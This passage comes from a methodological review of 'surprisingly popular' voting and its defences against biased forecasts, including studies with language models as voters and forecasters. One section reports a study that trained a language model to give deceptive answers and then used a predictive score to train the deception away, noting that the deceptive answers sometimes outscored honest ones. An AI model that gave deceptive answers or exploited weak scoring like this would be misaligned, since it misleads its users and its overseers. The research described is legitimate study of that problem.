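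The Com2Sense scores are the most puzzling. GPT-OSS-20B's individual answers were right 62.5% of the time, but its majority answers only 38.9%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 65.0% and 41.2%, and for Qwen3-32B, 51.7% and 28.3%. Majority answers can be less accurate than individual ones, but a gap this large requires the votes to be unanimous or nearly unanimous when the majority is right and close to evenly split when it is wrong.

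On the questions the majority got wrong, at least about 39% of GPT-OSS-20B's votes must have been correct. This minimum assumes that every vote was correct on the other questions. Two samples of 25 votes from such a close split would produce different majorities about one time in five. Yet the majority answer on Com2Sense changed between the two randomness settings in only 1.5% of cases, the lowest rate of any benchmark. A mistake in processing the answers therefore seems more likely than a real pattern in the votes.

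SP's largest improvement over majority voting, about six points, comes from this same GPT-OSS-20B result. Without Com2Sense, SP was ahead in four comparisons, behind in five and tied in six. The study provides no evidence that SP helps these models, but it is too small to rule out a modest benefit, because with 100 questions the reported uncertainty for a single accuracy is roughly eight to ten points in either direction. The benefit could also differ for models with better forecasts or more independent knowledge.

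### Other tests of the idea

Ai and colleagues, whose calculated predictions came up earlier, also compared SP with majority voting on real questions. They used groups of four models, one each from the GPT, Qwen, Llama and Phi families. Choosing either a stronger or a weaker model from each family gave 16 groups. They tested all of them on three tasks:

| Task | Number of items | Groups in which SP beat majority voting |
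|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two chatbot replies (UltraFeedback) | 56,380 | 15 of 16 |
| Answer exam questions with four options (MMLU) | 109,820 | 0 of 16 |
| Predict whether a mother will listen to a health message (ARMMAN) | 11,785 | 4 of 16 |

SP was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than majority voting on average in the first task and 2.3 points less accurate in the second. In the third, it was sometimes much less accurate. With one group, SP was right 69.5% of the time and majority voting 82.6%. These tests are far larger than Denisov-Blanch and colleagues'. They show that SP can beat majority voting with language models, but usually by little and only on some tasks.

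SP may have succeeded with chatbot replies partly because some of the weaker models tended to favor either the first or the second option. On the health task, GPT-3.5 picked the first option 76% of the time and the smaller Qwen model only 21%. Ai and colleagues saw similar habits on the other two tasks. The calculated predictions can include these habits, and SP can partly discount them, much as it did the art professionals' low guesses. With the four strongest models, which had little preference for either position on the health task, SP's advantage on chatbot replies was only 0.04 points.

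On the exams, models still shared mistakes often enough for a correction to be useful. At least two of the four strongest models chose the same wrong option on 13,886 questions, about 13% of the total, and majority voting was right on only 17% of these. But the predictions were pooled across questions, so the test can't show how well SP would work if models could forecast those particular mistakes.

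A related method asks for no forecasts at all. Goel (2023), in *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 models lists of possible answers and scored each answer with a ratio:

score = probability of the answer after the question / probability of the answer after a bare question mark

The method selects the answer with the highest ratio of its probability given the question to its probability without the specific question. The second probability takes the place of the predicted share. For example, if a question asks which Dutch city is the seat of government, Amsterdam may be a likely answer partly because it is better known than The Hague. Dividing by its probability without the question reduces this advantage and can lead the method to select The Hague.

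On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often attract popular misconceptions, the method raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points over standard ways of choosing an answer. It gained up to 70 points in some categories but didn't help in others. Goel notes that earlier researchers had used a similar ratio for a different reason, which was to correct for the low probability a model may give a correct answer when that probability is split among many wordings. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting for wording instead of popular mistakes. The method avoids errors in stated forecasts, but it requires choosing a neutral prompt, and a different prompt can change the ratios and the selected answer.

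Mytsyk and colleagues, who trained a model with the Bayesian truth serum, cite Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' results as a reason to reward surprising answers instead of plain agreement. The results support this less than the citation suggests, because SP is also based on surprise and did no better than majority voting. The two studies don't conflict, though, because Mytsyk and colleagues' method changes the model's answers and forecasts through training, while SP only chooses among answers the model already gives.

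Tests of SP with the strongest current models are hard to find, as are tests that combine human votes with model forecasts. Such a combination would avoid one problem in the 2026 study, because the model could forecast the answers of the same people who vote. But if a single model made all the forecasts, there would be no others to offset its errors.

A model that has memorized a published survey of the same question could also forecast the human vote too accurately for SP, which relies on differences between the actual and predicted votes. A test should therefore use questions whose survey results are not in the model's training data, and include enough questions that most people get wrong to show whether the forecasts help.

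## Which corrections remove which errors

An organizer who suspects biased predictions can correct them or switch to a rule that uses them differently. If a bias is the same on every question, the organizer can detect it from the votes and predictions without knowing any of the right answers. An error specific to one question is much harder to find, and most alternatives to surprisingly popular (SP) voting don't remove it.

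### A check that needs no correct answers

If respondents predict ideally, the gap between the actual and predicted vote shares for a fixed label such as "yes" averages zero over many questions. An ideal prediction is the average of the possible vote shares, weighted by their probabilities, so it is too high on some questions and too low on others, and these errors cancel out.

The model's Philadelphia question shows how. Respondents start with a 7/12 probability that yes is correct. If it is, 20/21 of them vote yes and the mean predicted share is 20/21 × 6/7 + 1/21 × 5/7, or 85.0%, so the gap for yes is +10.2 points. If no is correct, the gap for yes is −14.3 points. Weighting the two gaps by their prior probabilities gives:

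7/12 × 0.102 − 5/12 × 0.143 = 0

An average gap for yes of −8 points over many questions suggests that the group predicts about 8 points too many yes votes, so an organizer can subtract 8 points from every predicted yes share. The check needs a fair number of questions because gaps vary even when predictions are ideal. In the Philadelphia model, the gaps have a standard deviation of 12 points, so an average over 50 such questions would typically be 1.7 points from zero by chance.

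The organizer has to choose the label before seeing the votes, because the gap for a label that depends on the votes, such as "the majority answer", may not average zero even with ideal respondents. Over many questions like the one about Columbia, the gap for the majority answer would average +16.7 points, and subtracting that average would damage good predictions.

Predictions can be wrong on individual questions even when their average error is zero. If respondents overestimate the yes vote by 20 percentage points on half the questions and underestimate it by 20 on the other half, the errors cancel, but either one can still change which answer is selected. A pull towards 50% can also leave the average error near zero if yes is the popular answer about as often as no.

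The check can also indicate a bias that isn't there. It assumes that yes is correct about as often as respondents expect, but organizers often choose questions without trying to ensure this. In the studies of state capitals, for example, only 17 of the 50 statements were true. If all 50 questions had the Philadelphia model's numbers, the gap for yes would average −6.0 points even with ideal respondents. Correcting for this average would cut the winning margin on the Philadelphia question from 14.3 points to 8.3. In a set containing only false statements, the correction would remove the whole gap.

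### Fitting a line without erasing the gap

A pull towards 50%, or a stretch away from it, calls for a slope as well as a constant. The organizer can fit a line that relates each respondent's prediction to the actual vote, using many questions:

actual vote share = intercept + slope × individual prediction

With ideal predictions, the fitted line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. If everyone's predictions are pulled halfway to 50%, the slope is 2 and the intercept is −50%. On the Philadelphia question, this pull lowers the mean predicted yes share from 81% to 65.5%, which makes SP select yes. Applying the fitted line changes 65.5% back to 81%, so SP selects no again.

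It matters that the line is fitted to individual predictions instead of each question's mean. In the Philadelphia model, the mean prediction is 85.0% when 95.2% vote yes and 81.0% when 66.7% do. A line through these two points has a slope of 7 and reproduces both votes exactly, so every gap between the actual and predicted shares becomes zero, even though the original predictions had no bias. Fitting a separate correction to each question's own votes would have the same result on any set of questions. SP depends on the errors that ideal respondents would make in their predictions, and a correction that minimizes error removes those too.

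Independent noise causes a milder problem by making individual predictions vary more than the ideal ones, which flattens the fitted line. If ideal predictions and noise both have a standard deviation of 20 points, the slope falls to 0.5, as though respondents had overstated agreement. Applying that line to the crowd's mean would shrink it too much, because averaging has already removed most of the noise. The zero-average check doesn't have this problem if the noise averages zero.

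Researchers use more elaborate corrections when language models stand in for survey respondents. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, leave the model unchanged and train a separate program to convert its answers into estimates of people's answers. The program takes a question and several of the model's answers to it, and is trained on questions that people have also answered. Across three datasets, it reduced the error in estimates of a population's average answer by up to 58%.

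Their simulation illustrates when a straight-line correction is enough. When the human answer depended only on the average of the model's eight answers, giving the program that average worked as well as giving it all eight. When the human answer also depended on how much the eight answers varied, using all eight roughly halved the remaining squared error, from 0.148 to 0.077. A correction with only a slope and intercept would therefore miss a bias that is larger on questions where the model is uncertain.

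Such a program could supply the forecasts for an SP vote among people, as long as its training data didn't include votes on that question. Its forecasts would then be like those of an outsider who knows how people usually answer. Kambhatla and colleagues' experience with a fitted formula suggests that the gains for stated forecasts would be modest.

### Choosing the camp that predicts better

Another approach leaves the predictions alone and asks which camp made the better ones. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, by Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), had proposed finding experts this way when nobody knows how well they did in the past. A simpler version comes from Zhang, Jahani and colleagues, in *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, presented at a 2025 conference on collective intelligence. It has four steps:

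1. Respondents state the probability that a statement is true and predict the group's average probability.
2. The organizer divides them into those who think it is true and those who think it is false.
3. The organizer averages the predictions in each camp.
4. The camp whose average prediction is closer to the group's actual average wins.

In Zhang and colleagues' example, two of six people think a statement is false and predict a group average of 55%. The other four think it is true and predict 75%. The actual average is 60%, so the rule selects "false".

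The same rule works with vote shares, which makes it easier to compare with SP. As long as yes-voters predict more yes votes than no-voters do, yes wins if:

actual yes share > (yes-voters' mean prediction + no-voters' mean prediction) / 2

This method compares the actual share with an average of the two camps' predictions, as SP does, but weights the camps equally instead of by size. On the Philadelphia question, the midpoint between the camps' predictions of 86% and 71% is 78.6%. The actual "yes" share is 11.9 points lower, so the method picks "no".

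Equal weights completely remove the error that arises when all respondents add the same number of points to the predicted share of their own answer. One camp's mean prediction rises as much as the other's falls, so the midpoint doesn't change. In the earlier example, 80% vote correctly, supporters of the correct answer predict 77% for it, and opponents predict 67%. Adding 10 points of projection makes SP select the wrong answer, but the midpoint stays at 72%, so the camp rule still selects the right one.

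An error that shifts everyone's predictions in the same direction shifts the midpoint by the same amount, so the camp rule does not protect against shared bias in general. The camp rule is also more vulnerable than SP to respondents who have seen a poll. If only the yes-voters learn that 67% say Philadelphia is the capital, their predictions become perfect and the camp rule selects yes. SP would still select no, but by only 1.6 points.

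Zhang and colleagues prove that their rule selects the correct answer whenever people who answer correctly tend to predict the group better. This condition nearly restates what the rule requires to work, so the proof is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. The condition always holds in the two-coin model, but real respondents can violate it, for example if the informed minority wrongly assumes that most people share its knowledge.

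On 50 statements about state capitals, judged by 89 people, the camp rule reportedly made two mistakes and majority voting made 24. SP made five or seven, depending on the published version of the results. On 500 science statements, the camp rule and SP were almost level. The camp rule made 79 mistakes, SP made 81, and majority voting made 114. The camp rule's advantage over SP on state capitals may therefore be due more to that set of questions than to the rule.

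### Using confidence instead of votes

A vote records the same "yes" from someone who is certain and someone who is just over 50% confident. The method in *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* uses stated probabilities instead. An answer wins if the group's average probability for it is higher than respondents predicted. In theory, people with more informative evidence always have more influence on the result, which isn't true of SP. In the experiments, people who were right more often on similar questions contributed more to the decision, and the method beat SP on a set of 500 problems.

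Using voters' probabilities instead of their votes reduces the effect of small random changes of mind among uncertain voters. Someone who moves from 49% to 51% changes a whole vote but only two points of probability. However, this doesn't remove a shared error in the predictions, and a smaller shared error may be enough to change the result.

On the Philadelphia question, the group's average probability for yes is 50%, and ideal respondents predict an average of 57.1%. The gap is 7.1 points, half of SP's 14.3, because average beliefs differ less between the two worlds than votes do. Prediction errors can therefore change this method's answer more easily than SP's here, unless people predict average beliefs at least twice as accurately as they predict votes.

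### Why the prediction-normalised vote doesn't help with two options

The prediction-normalised vote, which Prelec and colleagues use for questions with several answers, looks as if it treats prediction errors differently. With two options, it doesn't. Let v be the vote share of yes, q₁ the yes share predicted by yes-voters, and q₀ the yes share predicted by no-voters. The normalised votes are:

yes: v × [1 + (1 − q₁)/q₀]

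no: (1 − v) × [1 + q₀/(1 − q₁)]

Both brackets have the same numerator, q₀ + 1 − q₁, when written as single fractions. Cancelling it leaves a comparison of v/q₀ with (1 − v)/(1 − q₁), so yes wins if:

v / (1 − v) > q₀ / (1 − q₁)

An answer wins the normalised vote under the same condition as it wins under SP. On the Philadelphia question, the normalised votes are 0.8 for yes and 2.0 for no. This looks more decisive than a 14-point gap, but any error in q₁ or q₀ that changes one rule's answer also changes the other's. An organizer who runs both rules therefore can't use their agreement to check the predictions.

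### Calculating predictions from past answers

Using counts of matching answers in place of stated predictions avoids misstated predictions. Ai and colleagues tried this for surprisingly popular (SP) voting, with mixed results. Their own methods use the same counts to estimate how reliable each model is.

Three models and two options are enough to show the principle. Suppose that the models' mistakes are independent, and that models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. If x₁ is the accuracy of model 1, then:

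(2x₁ − 1)² = (2 × 0.74 − 1)(2 × 0.66 − 1) / (2 × 0.62 − 1) = 0.64

This gives an accuracy of 90% for model 1, assuming it does better than guessing. The same calculation gives 80% for model 2 and 70% for model 3. Each model's vote then gets a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. Models 2 and 3 together can narrowly outvote model 1. Ai and colleagues prove that these weights are the best possible if the accuracies are right and the models err independently.

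With the four strongest models, weighted voting was right on 73.7% of the chatbot comparisons, compared with 72.2% for majority voting. On the exam questions, the figures were 90.4% and 89.3%. The gain was larger on the exam questions where at least two models had shared a mistake, where weighted voting was right on 25% and majority voting on 17%.

This approach removes errors in stated predictions but is vulnerable to shared errors in the answers. Suppose that models 1 and 2 are each right 70% of the time and always give identical answers, while model 3 is right 90% of the time and errs independently. Models 1 and 2 then each agree with model 3 on 66% of questions. Because the calculation treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, it estimates that the two identical models are 100% accurate and the best model only 66%.

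Ai and colleagues' other method, inverse surprising popularity, calculates what each model's answer would have predicted if the model had chosen a different option. With two options, this means adding the predicted votes to the actual votes instead of subtracting them. In the earlier example with two perfect models and two guessers, when the vote is tied, the correct answer has 2 actual votes and 2.33 predicted votes, so it now wins. Adding predicted votes makes sense when predicted agreement is a sign of reliability. On the Philadelphia question, adding respondents' own forecasts would reinforce the popular mistake.

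### Scoring the change in a forecast

A method from January 2026 compares two forecasts by the same predictor. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a language model, which they call an expert, to estimate how likely one participant's answer is before and after it sees another participant's answer:

score = log(probability after seeing the answer) − log(probability before seeing it)

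An answer scores well if it helps an ideal expert, who starts with only what everybody knows, predict what others wrote. On the Philadelphia question, this expert first predicts that 83% will vote yes. The prediction rises to 86% after the expert sees one yes answer, or falls to 71% if the expert sees one no answer instead. Since 67% actually vote yes, the no answer improves the prediction and scores +0.08 on average, while the yes answer makes it worse and scores −0.03.

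Some bias cancels because it affects both forecasts. If the right probabilities are 40% before and 60% after, an expert who halves both reports 20% and 30%, and the score doesn't change. In the Bayesian truth serum, halving the prediction would add 0.69 to the score.

On a yes-or-no question, the expert's error can't cancel completely. The probabilities of yes and no must add up to 100%, so an expert who halves the probability of yes in both forecasts raises the probability of no by a different factor in each. More of the error can cancel with long written answers, because much of it may concern wording or style that seems equally unlikely in both forecasts.

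The forecast made beforehand does not affect the organizer's comparison of two answers. The answer that leaves the expert with the better forecast wins, so the method resembles Zhang and colleagues' rule, but with one outside predictor instead of two camps. The table shows how large a shared error each rule can withstand on the model's two questions. This error shifts every prediction by the same number of points in the harmful direction.

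| Rule | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| SP and the prediction-normalised vote | 14.3 points | 25.0 points |
| Camp with the better prediction | 11.9 points | 29.2 points |
| Average confidence compared with its prediction | 7.1 points | 12.5 points |
| Change in an expert's forecast | 12.2 points | 28.4 points |

No rule is best on both questions, and each one fails if the shared error is large enough.

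Qiu and colleagues used their score mainly to discourage deceptive answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly was less effective.

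Small experts often worked better than large ones. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 500-million-parameter expert, but −0.04 with 3 billion parameters and −0.16 with 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror who, if able to work out the case alone, has little need of testimony, so it matters less whether a witness is honest. This may explain why larger experts distinguish answers less well, but it doesn't obviously explain a negative correlation.

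The method can also reward a mistake that most participants share. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones when at least two of the four participants were deceptive. This was less of a problem with a smaller expert, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge, the category closest to questions about state capitals.

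### More predictors or different ones

Adding models of the same kind does not remove the errors they share, and the larger group can do worse. When Ai and colleagues added the weaker member of each of the four model families to the four strongest models, majority voting fell from 72.2% to 70.2% on the chatbot comparisons and from 89.3% to 87.2% on the exams. Weighted voting also fell but still did better than majority voting.

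Adding a source with different errors helps more than adding predictions that share the same error. Suppose that all the language models share an error with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that people share an unrelated error of the same size. In a very large crowd, SP would get the Philadelphia question wrong 24% of the time if it used only the models' predictions. Averaging the models' mean with the people's mean would lower this to 16%, and including a third source with an unrelated error of the same size would lower it to 11%.

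The organizer should average the predictions within each source before combining the sources. Pooling 100 models and 30 people gives the models 77% of the weight and raises the risk from 16% to 19%. Weighting the sources equally makes sense only if they are about equally accurate. If people's errors are much smaller than the models', people's predictions should get more weight.

The organizer could use past votes on similar questions as the second source of predictions, or forecasts from people in another profession or country who don't follow the same news. The forecasters don't have to vote, but they need to know roughly how the group would split if each answer were true.

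Models may also differ enough that combining them helps in some tasks. Qiu and colleagues found that a combination of several experts usually predicted honesty better than its best single member, and that the advantage grew with the number of experts when the smaller ones had more weight. Whether combining models also improves forecasts of vote shares is an open question.

### Reporting how much error the result can absorb

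No correction removes every shared error, so the organizer should report how large a shared error would have to be to change the result. That size is the gap between the winning answer's actual and predicted popularity, which the organizer can calculate without knowing the ideal margin. If the winning answer is 14 points more popular than predicted, a shared error of less than 14 points can't have changed the result, apart from chance variation in the votes.

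A tolerance report compares the gap with the largest plausible shared error and gives no answer when the gap is smaller. It should also allow for chance, for example by adding two standard deviations of the gap to that error. The next table assumes 300 respondents, gaps that happen to match the ideal ones, and a largest plausible error of 9 points. Gong and colleagues found an average error of 9 points in a model's forecasts of Americans' opinions. Individual errors can exceed the average, so a cautious organizer would allow more.

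| Question | Gap | Allowance for shared error | Allowance for chance | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | 25.0 points | 9 points | 4.1 points | Yes |
| Philadelphia | 14.3 points | 9 points | 4.7 points | No |
| Hosseini and colleagues' example | 5.9 points | 9 points | 5.6 points | None |

The Philadelphia answer barely passes. With 30 respondents, the allowance for chance rises to 14.8 points, and the organizer would have to withhold the answer. The organizer would also have to withhold it with 300 respondents if a shared error of 15 points is plausible, as it was for some models' forecasts of opinion about Kamala Harris. The Columbia answer would still pass in either case.

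The largest plausible error is hard to choose. If one source predicts 81% and another 69%, at least one of them is off by six points or more, which sets a minimum. Agreement between sources is weaker evidence about the size of the error, because they may share the same mistake. The best guide is a set of similar questions with known answers, on which the organizer can count how often SP fails at each size of gap. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, an exploratory study, found that SP's confidence in its predictions matched their accuracy reasonably well. The organizer should set the limit before seeing the votes, to avoid the temptation to pick one that the preferred answer can pass.

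Whether the organizer needs to allow for shared error also depends on the error's direction. If the organizer has good reason to think that respondents predict too few yes votes on the Philadelphia question, no allowance is needed, because correcting the predictions would only widen the gap in favor of no. If SP had selected yes, however, the same bias alone could have produced that result.

When the report gives no answer, the majority answer isn't necessarily a safe fallback. In Prelec and colleagues' simulations with ideal respondents, a 90% majority was right about 90% of the time, but a 55% majority was right not much more than half the time.
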